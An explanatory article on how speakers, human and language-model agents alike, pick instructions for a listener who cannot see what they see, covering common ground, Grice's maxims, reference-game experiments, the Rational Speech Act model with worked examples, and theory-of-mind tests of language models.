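# How language-model agents choose instructions for a listener who cannot see what they see

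## Speaking to a listener who cannot see what you see

Giving instructions is harder when the speaker and the listener have seen different things. The speaker has to choose words that the listener can act on, but the listener may lack facts that the speaker takes for granted. Psychologists have studied how people cope with this since at least the 1960s. AI systems built on language models now face the same difficulty because they have begun to instruct one another.

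In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026), groups of four sat around a table to build a Lego structure three units wide, three deep and three layers high. Three members of each group, the Directors, each had a tablet showing one side of the target structure, but did not know which side it was. The fourth, the Builder, had no picture but was the only one who could touch the blocks. The group stopped when all three Directors agreed that the structure on the table matched their pictures.

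*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) prints half a minute of one session in full. The Builder asked whether a block was green. A Director said yes and told the Builder to stick it on top of the blue, but when the Builder chose a spot, the answer was no four times in a row. A Director then said that "the yellow that we have" looked green in their own picture. The Builder suggested a darkish green, was told no again, and objected that there was no yellow over there. After more questions about which block was which, a Director said "The long", and the Builder settled on one block as the yellow one. Once a Director had confirmed that "the bottom one is green", the Builder took a small red block off the structure.

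Removing one red block took 23 turns and just under 30 seconds. Nobody had said "red" or asked aloud for anything to be removed. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) explain the move as preparation, because the red block sat on top of the one that needed correcting.

Each Director's picture was private information, meaning task-relevant facts that one party has and its partner lacks. The task therefore involved partial observability, in which each party sees only part of the state that matters to the task. The participants slowly built up common ground by talking. Common ground is what the partners know and know that they all know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) opens with an example that shows why the second condition matters. A woman emails two men, separately, that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men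 have the news, but neither knows that the other has it. If she had written to them jointly, her visit would have been common ground. Two Directors whose pictures meet at a corner are in the same position as the two men. Both can see the corner block, but until one of them says so, neither can count on the other having seen it.

Most groups eventually built the correct structure. Excluding one outlier, the groups that Zhu and colleagues annotated took about seven minutes on average, with 190 utterances and 33 block moves. That is roughly six utterances per move, so the 23-turn removal was unusually hard. The outlier group talked for nearly 54 minutes, produced 1,399 utterances and still built the wrong structure. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to widespread confusion about the task and the available information, which left the group with little common ground.

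A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. It becomes an agent when surrounding software gives it a goal and carries out the actions it writes, such as a file edit or a message to another agent. At each step the model sees only its context, the material the software has given it. Two agents with separate contexts are therefore in the same position as the Director and Builder, even when the same model runs both, because what one has read or worked out reaches the other only through a message. In Nath and colleagues' simulated version of the block task, each Director model receives its own view of the target and reasons in private before it writes a message. The Builder model receives the message but not the view or the reasoning. The same gap arises when a lead agent writes a brief for a helper.

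### Grice's maxims at the building table

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1967 that conversation works because participants expect one another to cooperate, each contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He set out this expectation in four maxims, which VanderHoeven and colleagues have applied to the block task. Suppose a Director is about to speak and has a picture showing a large orange block across the middle and right of the bottom layer.

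- Quality: say only what you have grounds to believe. A Director who asks for a red block in that place breaks this one, whether by lying or by misreading the picture.
- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs and no more. "Put an orange block at the bottom" leaves out the size and the exact position. A recital of the whole picture buries the one step the Builder can take now.
- Relation: say what bears on the task at this moment. If the orange block is already in place, asking for it again gets the group no further.
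- Manner: be clear. "The middle one" could mean the middle layer or the middle column, and "left" changes its meaning from one side of the table to the next.

Breaking one maxim can do more damage than breaking another. VanderHoeven and colleagues call an instruction fully actionable if it passes two tests. The first covers quality and relation, and requires that everything the instruction asserts be true in the Director's private view and that at least some of it not yet be true of the board. The second is a ratio. The numerator counts only what the instruction asserts and the Director's view supports. The denominator counts everything the instruction could mean, on any reading, plus everything the Director still has to convey. Padding and ambiguity increase the denominator, while omission leaves some of what the Director has to convey out of the numerator, so each lowers the ratio below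 one.

A capable listener can often make up for a low ratio by guessing well, but even a capable listener can only get a good result from a request for the wrong block by luck, because the request contains nothing correct to recover. This distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable failures is probably the most useful part of the scheme. The second test on its own looks too strict. If a Director still has nine blocks to convey and sensibly asks for one of them, the ratio is about one ninth, even though the Builder knows exactly what to do.

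The maxims matter to listeners as much as to speakers. Listeners can understand more than a remark's literal meaning by combining its words with the context and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. This is called pragmatic inference. "The long" is an incomplete phrase, but it was easy to take as a correction because the Director was trying to help and said it right after the Builder had pointed to the wrong block.

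The Builder needed theory of mind to hear it that way. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, views and goals to others and to act on them. The Builder had to infer that the Director's picture showed something different and that the Director wanted to correct the mistake. Speakers need the same ability to predict how a listener will interpret their words, and researchers have described this prediction in a formal model.

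### Referring as joint work

Much of the evidence on people comes from reference games, in which a speaker has to get a listener to pick one item out of a set. *Changing ideas about reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) illustrates an older view of these games with a small circle among other figures. The speaker has to say "the small circle" because "the circle" and "the small figure" would each fit another figure too. On this view, the speaker refers alone and in one step, by finding a description just specific enough to single out the item and saying it.

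*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) reports an experiment with eight pairs of students. The students in each pair sat on opposite sides of an opaque screen with identical sets of twelve cards. The cards showed tangram figures, which are silhouettes made from seven simple shapes. The speaker's cards were in a target order, and the listener had to rearrange a shuffled set to match, with both free to talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then shuffled both sets and the pair repeated the task, for six rounds in all. Listeners put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

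Pairs talked less about each figure as the rounds went on. One speaker first described a figure as looking like "a person who's ice skating", except with two arms stuck out in front. By the third round it was "the person ice skating, with two arms", and by the last it was "the ice skater". Across all pairs, speakers used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair who went from 54 words and six turns on a figure to four words and two turns, and lists several other studies with the same result.

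Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attribute the saving to collaboration between speaker and listener. The speaker presents a description, and the listener either accepts it, by saying "okay" or letting the conversation move on, or delays acceptance with a question, a doubtful "um" or silence. If acceptance is delayed, the two repair or expand the description until both consider it good enough, and it then becomes part of their common ground. Listeners asked for more detail on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. The simplest exchanges, consisting of a single description and an "okay", rose from 18% of placements to 84%.

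Part of this may have happened because speakers need fewer words when fewer figures remain on the table. Descriptions got shorter within each round, by 4.6 words per position in the first. But the pool of remaining figures shrinks just as fast in round six, when the decline was only 0.4 words per position. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that speakers had come to rely on agreed descriptions instead of comparison with the remaining figures. The contrast is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because descriptions in round six averaged eight words and could not have lost four or five at every position.

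### Whether people allow for a partner's view

Speakers' own memory could also explain the tangram results, because it contained everything in the pair's common ground. Someone who says "the ice skater" in round six may be repeating the first phrase that comes to mind, without thinking about the partner. The psychologist Boaz Keysar raised this kind of objection in *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997), arguing that to show an effect of common ground, an experiment must keep the information constant and vary only whether the partners share it. But an older finding counts against pure habit. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs report that Krauss and Weinheimer found in 1964 that people shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could talk back.

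Keysar and colleagues later used a task in which the listener can see objects that the speaker cannot. Both look at the same grid of objects, but covers hide some cells from the speaker. The speaker asks for "the tape". Both people can see a cassette tape, but only the listener can see a roll of sticky tape behind one of the covers. A listener who keeps the speaker's view in mind should choose the cassette. Yet in experiments that Keysar's group published in 2000 and 2003, listeners often went for the hidden roll.

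The group proposed that people start from their own view, which comes to mind most easily, and adjust towards the other person's only as far as their spare mental effort allows. Horton and Keysar had reported a similar pattern in 1996, when they found that speakers under time pressure made less allowance for what their partner could see. Not everyone accepted the explanation, because several eye-tracking studies found signs that people take the other person's view into account from the first moments, when the pull of their own view should be strongest.

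Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, raised a different doubt about Keysar's listener experiments, because the speaker was a confederate who read from a script. A real, cooperative speaker who noticed the covers would know that the listener might see objects she could not, and would say more than "the tape" to avoid confusion. Listeners would expect that extra detail. If so, some of their mistakes came from trusting the speaker to be specific enough.

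Their first experiment tested whether speakers take this care. They recruited pairs online and kept 83 pairs after exclusions. Both players saw a three-by-three grid of objects that varied in shape, colour and texture, and the speaker typed messages to get the listener to click on a target. In half of the 24 rounds, curtains hid two cells from the speaker but not the listener. Separately, in half of the rounds, another visible object had the same shape as the target.

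When the target was the only visible object of its shape, a short description such as "the star" would have identified it, but speakers typed 1.25 more words on average with curtains present than without them. These extra words described colour and, above all, texture. Adding a visible object of the same shape to a grid without curtains lengthened messages by only 0.56 words. The curtains never hid an object of the target's shape, so the listener didn't need the added detail to find the target. The speakers were responding to what the listener might be seeing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they considered only their own view.

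In their second experiment, Hawkins and colleagues reused the objects from the 2003 study on a four-by-four grid with five covered cells, and kept 116 pairs. On the critical rounds, the original scripted wording appeared in the speaker's chat box in one condition, while speakers in the other wrote whatever they liked. Listeners tried to move the hidden object in 51% of critical rounds with the script and 20% without it.

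Independent judges then rated how well each description fitted the target and the hidden object. The scripted phrases fitted the hidden object at least as well as the target. The speakers' own phrases fitted the target much better than the hidden object, although the speakers did not know what was behind the covers. Listeners also learned from their mistakes, and across both conditions the error rate fell from 43% on the first critical round to 30% on the fourth.

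So Keysar's result held up, but much of it depended on a speaker who said less than people normally would. The 51% is also not a general rate of human error. When Hawkins and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous messages on the simpler grid from their first experiment, listeners avoided the hidden object almost every time. The 2003 objects are harder because some pairs share a name and others differ only slightly in size.

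Listeners with free speakers were still wrong a fifth of the time, and three of the eight sets of objects produced the vast majority of those errors. The worst set had two brushes, a round one in plain view and a flat one behind a cover, so alike that almost any added detail fitted both. Speakers often added detail, as in "the clear audio cassette tape" when they could see only one tape of any kind. But they could not know which detail would distinguish the target from the hidden object, because only the listener could see both.

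## Choosing an instruction by simulating the listener

A speaker who cannot see behind the covers can still estimate which description is most likely to work. The standard way to compute this is the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. The speaker imagines how a listener would interpret each possible message, then favours messages that would lead the listener to the right object without using too many words. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) tested the model on simple reference games. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) extended it to speakers who know only part of the facts.

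### From a literal listener to a pragmatic one

Suppose a table holds a small red block, a large red block and a large blue block, and the speaker may use only one of the words "small", "large", "red" and "blue". The calculation starts with a literal listener, who uses only the conventional meaning of the words. When this listener hears "red", they rule out the blue block and are equally likely to pick either red block.

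Write z for the thing the speaker means and u for the message. L₀(z | u) is the probability that the literal listener picks z after hearing u, which here is one half for each red block. If people were likelier to mention some objects than others, those prior probabilities, P(z), would tilt the listener's choice. The speaker then gives each message a utility:

U(u, z) = log L₀(z | u) − cost(u)

Ignoring cost, a message certain to work scores 0, one that works half the time scores −0.69 (using the natural logarithm), and one that never works scores minus infinity. The cost represents effort, such as an extra word. Frank and Goodman held it constant because the words in their experiment were about equally complex.

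People do not always pick the best message, so the model has the speaker choose with some randomness:

S₁(u | z) ∝ exp(α × U(u, z))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The number α controls how strictly the speaker follows utility. At zero, every message is equally likely, and as α rises, the speaker increasingly favors the one with the highest utility. When α is 1 and utility includes no penalty for any word, the chance of using a word is inversely proportional to the number of objects it fits. "Small" fits one block and "red" fits two, so a speaker who means the small red block says "small" two thirds of the time and "red" one third of the time. A speaker who means the large red block says "large" and "red" equally often.

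A pragmatic listener also reasons about why the speaker chose those words. This listener works backwards from the speaker's choice by Bayes' rule:

L₁(z | u) ∝ S₁(u | z) × P(z)

A speaker says "red" with probability one third when they mean the small red block and one half when they mean the large one. If both blocks were equally likely beforehand, a pragmatic listener who hears "red" assigns a 60% probability to the large one, compared with the literal listener's 50%. The pragmatic listener favors the large block because a speaker who meant the small one would probably have said "small".

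Frank and Goodman tested the parts of this model separately on 745 people recruited online. Each person saw three objects and divided 100 points of bets among the options. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group guessed the object from a word they did not know, which gave an estimate of the prior. A third group guessed the object from an ordinary word such as "blue". The first group's bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 and the third group's at 0.99. These correlations are somewhat inflated because some of the predictions were 0 or 100. Without these extremes, the third group's correlation was 0.87, which is still high for such a simple model.

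Goodman and Stuhlmüller's version covers a speaker who has not seen everything. She averages the utility of each message over the states of the world she considers possible, and the listener takes her limited knowledge into account. In their first experiment, 50 people read stories like this one: Laura has received three letters and reports that some of them have checks inside. Readers took "some" to mean "not all" if Laura had looked at all three letters, but not if she had looked at only one or two, as the model predicts. This matters for instructions because it shows that listeners interpret a word based on what they think the speaker knows.

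### When the listener may see another block

Laura was unsure about the letters. A speaker giving instructions may know exactly which block she wants and be unsure only about what the listener can see. Hawkins and colleagues handle this with the same kind of average, taken over the listener's possible views. Write v for one such view and P(v) for the speaker's estimate of how likely it is:

U(u, z) = Σ P(v) × log L₀(z | u, v) − cost(u)

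The sum runs over every view the speaker thinks possible. Suppose the target is a small red block and the speaker can see no other red block, so "red" is enough to identify it from her view. There is a 50% chance that the listener can also see a large red block. Let α be 4, and let the penalty for the extra word in "small red" be 0.1.

A speaker who assumes that the listener sees what she sees expects both "red" and "small red" to succeed every time. "Red" scores 0 and "small red" scores −0.1. The exponentials of four times these scores are 1 and 0.67, so she says "small red" about 40% of the time (0.67/1.67).

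A speaker who allows for the hidden block gives "red" a lower score. Half the time "red" is certain to work, which adds 0 to the score. The other half of the time, a literal listener has to guess between two red blocks, which adds 0.5 × log 0.5, or −0.35. "Small red" works in both views, so its score stays at −0.1. The exponentials are now 0.25 for "red" and 0.67 for "small red", so the speaker says "small red" about 73% of the time.

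| Message | Score if the view is shared | How often chosen | Score if a block may be hidden | How often chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0 | 60% | −0.35 | 27% |
| "small red" | −0.10 | 40% | −0.10 | 73% |

With these message penalties, the extra word becomes the better choice once the chance of a second, hidden red block exceeds about 14%. The parameter α sets how strongly a speaker favours the higher-scoring message. The two speakers are hard to tell apart at α = 1, when they say "small red" 48% and 56% of the time, but at α = 10 the figures are 27% and 92%.

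The speaker also has to predict whether the listener will consider the hidden block. A listener who remembered that the speaker could not see it would ignore it, and "red" would be enough. Hawkins and colleagues give the listener a weight from 0, where they consider everything they can see, to 1, where they consider only what the speaker can see. The worked example uses a weight of 0. The speaker adds "small" partly in case the listener considers the hidden block, so a higher weight makes the extra word less useful. At 0.5, a listener who sees both blocks and hears "red" picks the right one 75% of the time, and the speaker's use of "small red" drops to 54%.

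An added detail may also fail to help, as with the two brushes. If a hidden red block is as likely to be small as large, "small red" does not distinguish the two blocks in a quarter of all cases, and the speaker says it only 57% of the time.

Taking the partner's view into account takes effort, and Hawkins and colleagues also asked how much effort is worthwhile. They gave the speaker her own weight, from 0 for ignoring hidden objects to 1 for allowing for them fully, and penalized higher weights. As the weight rose in their simulation, the speaker switched from "the square" to "the blue square" at 0.36 and to "the blue checked square" at 0.72. With a moderate penalty, the best weights were 0.36 for the speaker and 0.51 for the listener.

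When Hawkins and colleagues fitted the model to the people who had described objects on the grid with curtains, the speakers' weight came out close to 1. The researchers suspect that their grid was too easy for effort to matter. In *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*, Heller reports that people who took turns speaking and listening in a conversation task gave their own perspective more weight than their partner's at least some of the time. The averaged utility is probably best read as the standard for a speaker who can spare the effort.

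### Learned speakers and listeners

The calculation so far needs a list of every possible message, but there are too many sentences that might describe a route through a building to list them all. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) avoids this problem by using two neural networks trained on human-written instructions for sequences of actions. The base speaker turns actions into sentences, and the base listener turns sentences into actions.

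To write an instruction, the combined system drew 20 candidate sentences from the base speaker, then used the base listener to calculate how likely each was to produce the intended actions. It chose the candidate with the highest weighted product of the two networks' probabilities. Including the speaker's probability helped prevent it from choosing odd sentences that happened to score well with the listener.

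Fried and colleagues then asked people to follow the instructions in four simulated settings. They used 50 action sequences from each setting, with three people per sequence. The percentages show how often people reached the intended result.

| Setting | Base speaker alone | With a simulated listener | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through hallways | 62.8% | 75.2% | 73.2% |
| Mixing and draining beakers | 29.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
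| Moving figures in a scene | 31.3% | 69.3% | 78.0% |
| Rearranging tangram shapes | 60.0% | 88.0% | 66.0% |

The gains ran from 12.4 to 46 percentage points. In the tangram setting, people followed the system's instructions better than those written by other people. In one sequence, where a shape had to be removed and put back, the human writer and the base speaker both left out where it should go, while the combined system included the position. The benefit did not come merely from using more networks, since the gains were about as large when Fried and colleagues compared the system with a base speaker built from the same total number of networks.

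In two of the settings, the better instructions overlapped less with the human-written ones than the base speaker's instructions did, so training a system to sound like people may not make it easier to follow. Reasoning about the speaker also helped the listener network, but less, with gains of 0 to 11 points.

These networks are far weaker than current language models, and the base speaker left a lot of room for improvement, so gains of 46 points are unlikely today. The procedure has carried over to language models. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a system by Liu and colleagues in which a language model simulates an audience's reactions before the system settles on a message. Human judges preferred its results to those of simpler versions. *On the Same Wavelength* (2025) reports that language models produced better messages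 with RSA than when they were asked for a message directly or reasoned step by step first.

Fried and colleagues' simulated listener received the same description of the surroundings as the speaker. It could detect an ambiguous sentence, but the system did not separately estimate what the person receiving the instruction could see, which is a serious limitation under partial observability.

### Updating beliefs over several turns

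In a conversation, the speaker can use each reply to update its guess about the listener's view. The survey *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) found that most of these recursive models covered only a single turn. Models of longer exchanges tended to be simpler in other ways, for example by leaving out what each party thinks the other believes about them.

*Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (Khani, Goodman and Liang, 2018) describes a game in which two players see the same coloured shapes, but one sees only the letter on each shape and the other only the digit. They exchange messages of one or two words to find a shape with a particular combination, such as B2. In one game, the player who could see the letters said "square". Her partner concluded that the square probably had a B, but could see that its digit was not 2 and replied "circle". The first player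 then realised that the square must be wrong, since her partner would otherwise have clicked on it, and chose a circle with a B.

Khani and colleagues collected 1,680 such games from 168 pairs of people. Their model combined planning ahead, inference from past messages and reasoning about the partner's strategy. It predicted the players' moves better than versions without planning or without reasoning about strategy. A version that forgot the distant past did worse on long games but better on short ones.

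Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Rational Speech Act*, built the tracking of beliefs into RSA itself. Each of two agents has private information, and together they have to find an answer that depends on both. The speaker's choice of message depends on the speaker's own information and the dialogue so far. The listener combines the message and the dialogue with the listener's own information to work out the answer. Each also keeps a running estimate of what the other one knows, which they calculate by asking how likely the other's past messages would have been under each possibility:

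belief(m) ∝ P(m) × S(u₁ | m) × S(u₂ | m, earlier dialogue) × …

Here m is a possible value of the partner's private information, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the partner's messages. A small version of Estienne and colleagues' test game shows the effect. Three cards each have a letter, A or B, and a number, 1 or 2. One player sees only the letters, and the other sees only the numbers. They are looking for a card marked A1. On each turn a player names a position.

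Suppose the player with the letters has at least one A and always names the position of an A, chosen at random. Seven three-letter sequences are possible. The player says "two". Someone holding BAB would say this every time, someone with AAB or BAA half the time, and someone with AAA a third of the time. The partner's belief in BAB therefore rises from 14% to 43%. On a later turn, the player says "three". Only BAA and AAA fit both messages, and the partner's beliefs in them become 69% and 31%, respectively. In the full model, speakers also consider how the partner is likely to interpret each message.

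The speaker uses these beliefs to choose the next message. It averages the utility of each option over what the partner may know, as in the hidden-block example, but the probabilities now come from the conversation. Estienne and colleagues derive the rules from a single quantity that the agents maximise on every turn. This quantity is the variety in the speaker's messages plus α times the listener's expected success, after subtracting a penalty for the message.

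Over 500 rounds of the card game, the model identified the answer more often than versions of RSA that ignored the dialogue. Estienne and colleagues then tried it on scripted conversations between doctors and patients, with a small language model supplying the initial probabilities. Here it barely differed from ordinary RSA, and both found the right disease in 8.5% of cases, compared with 7.9% without pragmatic reasoning. They attribute this to the doctor's beliefs about the patient, which hardly changed during the conversation. Tracking beliefs across the dialogue can't help much when the messages are nearly as likely under one possibility as under another.

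The human block builders had to do this sort of updating with several speakers at once. VanderHoeven and colleagues use RSA to interpret the 23 turns before the Builder removed the red block. On their reading, the Builder at first thought many structures were possible, because the Directors seemed to disagree about colours, and asked questions to narrow them down. The Directors answered with more informative descriptions. Estienne and colleagues' equations allow for only two parties, so they would need extending to cover this case.

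### Bounded pragmatic speakers

Language models add a complication, because they come with strong habits of their own about which sentences to write. Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, put those habits into the formula:

S(u | z, c) ∝ S_base(u | z, c) × L(z | u, c)

The context is c, and z is again what the speaker wants to convey. The base speaker, S_base, proposes likely messages. The listener model, L, estimates how likely the listener is to recover z from the message. The speaker is "bounded" because it has limited computing power and needs the base speaker to narrow the search.

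This is close to RSA. If α is 1 and the cost of a message is the negative logarithm of its probability under the base speaker, so that less probable sentences have higher costs, the two formulas are identical. The base speaker's preferences can easily outweigh the listener's predicted success. Suppose the base speaker says "red" 80% of the time and "small red" 20%, while the listener model gives them success rates of 75% and 100%. The products are 0.6 and 0.2, so the resulting speaker still says "small red" only a quarter of the time. Fried and colleagues could change this balance by adjusting the weights on the two probabilities.

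Nguyen points out that any language model fits the formula if it serves as both base speaker and listener, because squaring its probabilities doesn't change which message is most likely. Fitting the formula is therefore no evidence that a model represents its listener. Nguyen calls this case trivial and finds it useful mainly because it separates the base speaker from the listener, which developers can improve independently.

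The more interesting claim concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models. People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards while penalising it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If R(u) is the reward for a message, S₀ is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is:

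S(u | z, c) ∝ S₀(u | z, c) × exp(R(u) / β)

In Nguyen's reading, the original model is the base speaker and the reward takes the place of the listener model. Computing the right-hand side for every possible message would be too slow, so training produces a fast model that approximates it. Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) interprets Nguyen as proposing that training from feedback gives models something like theory of mind for anticipating a listener's interpretation. The algebra does not show this, because any reward would produce the same formula, even one that favoured long answers. Whether the reward works as a listener model depends on what it has learned to predict.

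Nguyen acknowledges that a reward model may capture little about the listener. A full model of the listener would be like a completed table, with a row for each thing a speaker might mean and a column for each message. Looking up a message would show everything the listener might take it to mean. A reward model fills in only the row for the intended meaning. It can give a summary six out of ten, but the score doesn't show whether the summary was too long or inaccurate. It also predicts only a person's immediate judgement, not what happens once someone acts on the message.

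A further problem is that the person rating an agent's instructions is usually not the partner who receives them. Someone rating a Director's message might see the Director's prompt, including the picture of the target. "Put the red one next to the blue one" looks clear to a reader who already knows which blocks those are. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to give high scores to messages that make sense from the speaker's side. The ratings would not train it to account for the Builder seeing two red blocks. The weakness is in the data, not in Nguyen's formula. Ratings based on whether partners with different views picked the right block would bring the reward model closer to what L is supposed to contain.

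Nguyen lists three reasons why a bounded pragmatic speaker can fail:

- Limited search. The base speaker gives the best message too little probability. If it would write that message once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 20 independent candidates includes it only about 2% of the time, and even a perfect listener model cannot choose a message it never sees.
- Flawed pragmatics. The listener model does not behave like the actual listener. The speaker who assumed a shared view in the worked example had this problem.
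- Inefficient or faulty inference. Both parts are good, but the procedure that combines them fails to find the best message in a reasonable time.

These failures can all produce the same bad instruction. To tell them apart, Nguyen describes a test proposed by Zhao and colleagues, in which the model writes several candidates and a person ranks them in place of the listener model. If the person's choice works much better than the model's, the model had good candidates but chose badly. If the person's choice also works poorly, the search probably didn't find a good candidate. For the block task, the person would need to know what the Builder sees, or they would repeat the mistake the test is meant to detect. Nath and colleagues have since extended Nguyen's formula to several speakers who each see part of the target.

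### Messages, partners and depth

RSA assumes that the speaker and listener agree on which messages were available. This matters because changing the available messages can change which object the listener thinks a word refers to. With the three blocks from earlier, a pragmatic listener who heard "red" put 60% on the large red block. If the word "small" is removed from the vocabulary, a speaker who means the small red block can only say "red", and the same listener puts 67% on the small one.

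Language models offer a partial answer because they can generate plausible alternatives for each situation. *(RSA)^2* (2025), which applies RSA to figurative language, has a model write 50 alternatives for each context and uses their probabilities under the model as the prior. This removes the need for a fixed list, but the speaker and listener may still use different alternatives, which is a concern when they are different models.

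The assumption of a known listener is harder to defend. Frank and Goodman assume that both parties share a context and a vocabulary. Averaging over the listener's possible views relaxes this assumption but requires a probability for each view, and the worked example simply assumed 50%. In Estienne and colleagues' model, the agents revise their estimates as they talk, but both start with the same correct account of how private facts relate to answers. Those private facts also stay fixed throughout, whereas a Builder's view of the board changes with every move.

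Even a rough listener model can be useful. *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* (2021) uses one that has access only to the speaker's own view, so it can only approximate whether the partner will be able to identify an object. Adding it still improved the system's messages. The speaker's estimate in the worked example doesn't have to be exact either. The threshold is 14%, so a speaker would prefer "small red" whether it put the chance of a hidden red block at 30% or 70%.

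A listener can also go wrong by assuming too much about the speaker. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues note that inferring more than the words literally say may lead to the wrong interpretation if the speaker did not choose them cooperatively. A speaker who picks a true word at random is as likely to say "red" for the small red block as for the large one, so the pragmatic listener's 60% is too high. *Colors in Context* (2017) handles this uncertainty by blending a literal and a pragmatic listener with adjustable weights. An agent with an unfamiliar partner could start with such a blend and adjust the weights as evidence comes in.

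The remaining assumption is that the speaker and listener have the capacity for this reasoning. In principle, the speaker could model a listener who models a speaker who models a listener, and so on. In the three-block example, the first round of reasoning raises the probability the listener assigns to the large red block from 50% to 60%, and another round raises it only to 64%. Goodman and Stuhlmüller used a single level and found that its predictions correlated with people's bets at 0.96, which suggests that people do not reason much deeper than that.

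The number of possible views adds more computation than the depth of reasoning does. For a game with six cards, ordinary RSA compares 64 possible meanings with six messages, or 384 combinations in each round of reasoning. Estienne and colleagues' model has to consider every pairing of what the two players might hold, with every answer and every message, or about 172,000 combinations. A Director's picture in the block task has nine cells. If each cell could be any of five colours, one Director alone could have nearly two million possible pictures. An agent could consider a small sample of likely views, much as Fried and colleagues considered a small sample of sentences, but the sample could leave out the one view in which the instruction fails.

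## Whether language models track what the listener sees and believes

The speaker in the hidden-block example had to estimate what the listener could see and then let that estimate affect the choice of words. A language model might manage one and not the other. Suppose a model has to get a partner to pick up a small red block, and its prompt mentions that the partner also has a large red one. Three abilities come into play:

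- Answering questions about the partner. If someone asks how many red blocks the partner can see, the model answers "two".
- Representing the partner's view during the task. The model takes the second red block into account without anyone asking about it.
- Changing the message. The model writes "small red" for this partner, and "red" for a partner who has only one red block.

Most tests measure the first ability, but instructions depend on the third. The third is harder to demonstrate because a model that writes "small red" to every listener does just as well with this partner as a model that has the ability.

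### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour rationally to theirs). They argue that most benchmarks measure only the literal kind. That may be enough for testing people, who usually act on their own predictions, but language models might not.

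The literal measure is how often the model predicts its partner's moves correctly. The functional measure is regret, or how much reward the model missed out on:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward the model earned in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward the best response to this partner would have earned. The same idea applies to instructions. In the hidden-block example, "red" works 75% of the time with a literal listener, and "small red" works every time. If the extra word carries no penalty, saying "red" has an expected regret of 0.25.

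Riemer and colleagues used a much simpler task, in which models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. A win earned 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chose at random would have a regret of about 1 per round.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
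| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move but still played about as badly as chance. Telling Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do didn't fully solve the problem either. The model's regret was still 0.238 per round, almost three times that of a simple program with no language model.

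By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before it answers, played very well but predicted badly when asked. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of theory of mind implies the other. The DeepSeek model played well at first, but its play got worse against a partner whose moves depended on the model's own, and its regret rose to 0.906.

These are old models playing games without any conversation, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would instruct a partner. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes models' stated predictions as an inconsistent guide to their actions, a problem it calls the knowing-doing gap.

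### Acting on what someone else can see

Several newer studies give models a version of Keysar's task, in which the listener can see an object that the speaker cannot. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. The model played the listener and saw blocks on a table, with a speaker on the far side. A partition hid one block from the speaker. In one scene, the speaker asked for "the largest block" when the largest was the hidden one. The model should have chosen the largest block that the speaker could see.

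The nine models correctly listed the blocks visible to the speaker 71.3% of the time, but they chose the right block to move only 12.0% of the time. Seven chose the wrong block in all twelve scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the right one in one scene, and Gemini 3.0 Pro chose the right one in all twelve. Adults in earlier studies also showed a gap between these two tasks, of about 44 percentage points, compared with 59 for the models.

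A control condition suggests that the models could recognise the blocks and follow the request. When the correct block was the largest or smallest in the model's own view, all seven models that took this version got at least eleven of twelve right. In another test, Zhang and colleagues first asked which blocks the speaker could see, and immediately afterwards asked which one to move. Accuracy on the move rose from 12.0% to 59.3%, although GPT-5.4 still got none right. Most of the models seemed to have the information but need a reminder to use it.

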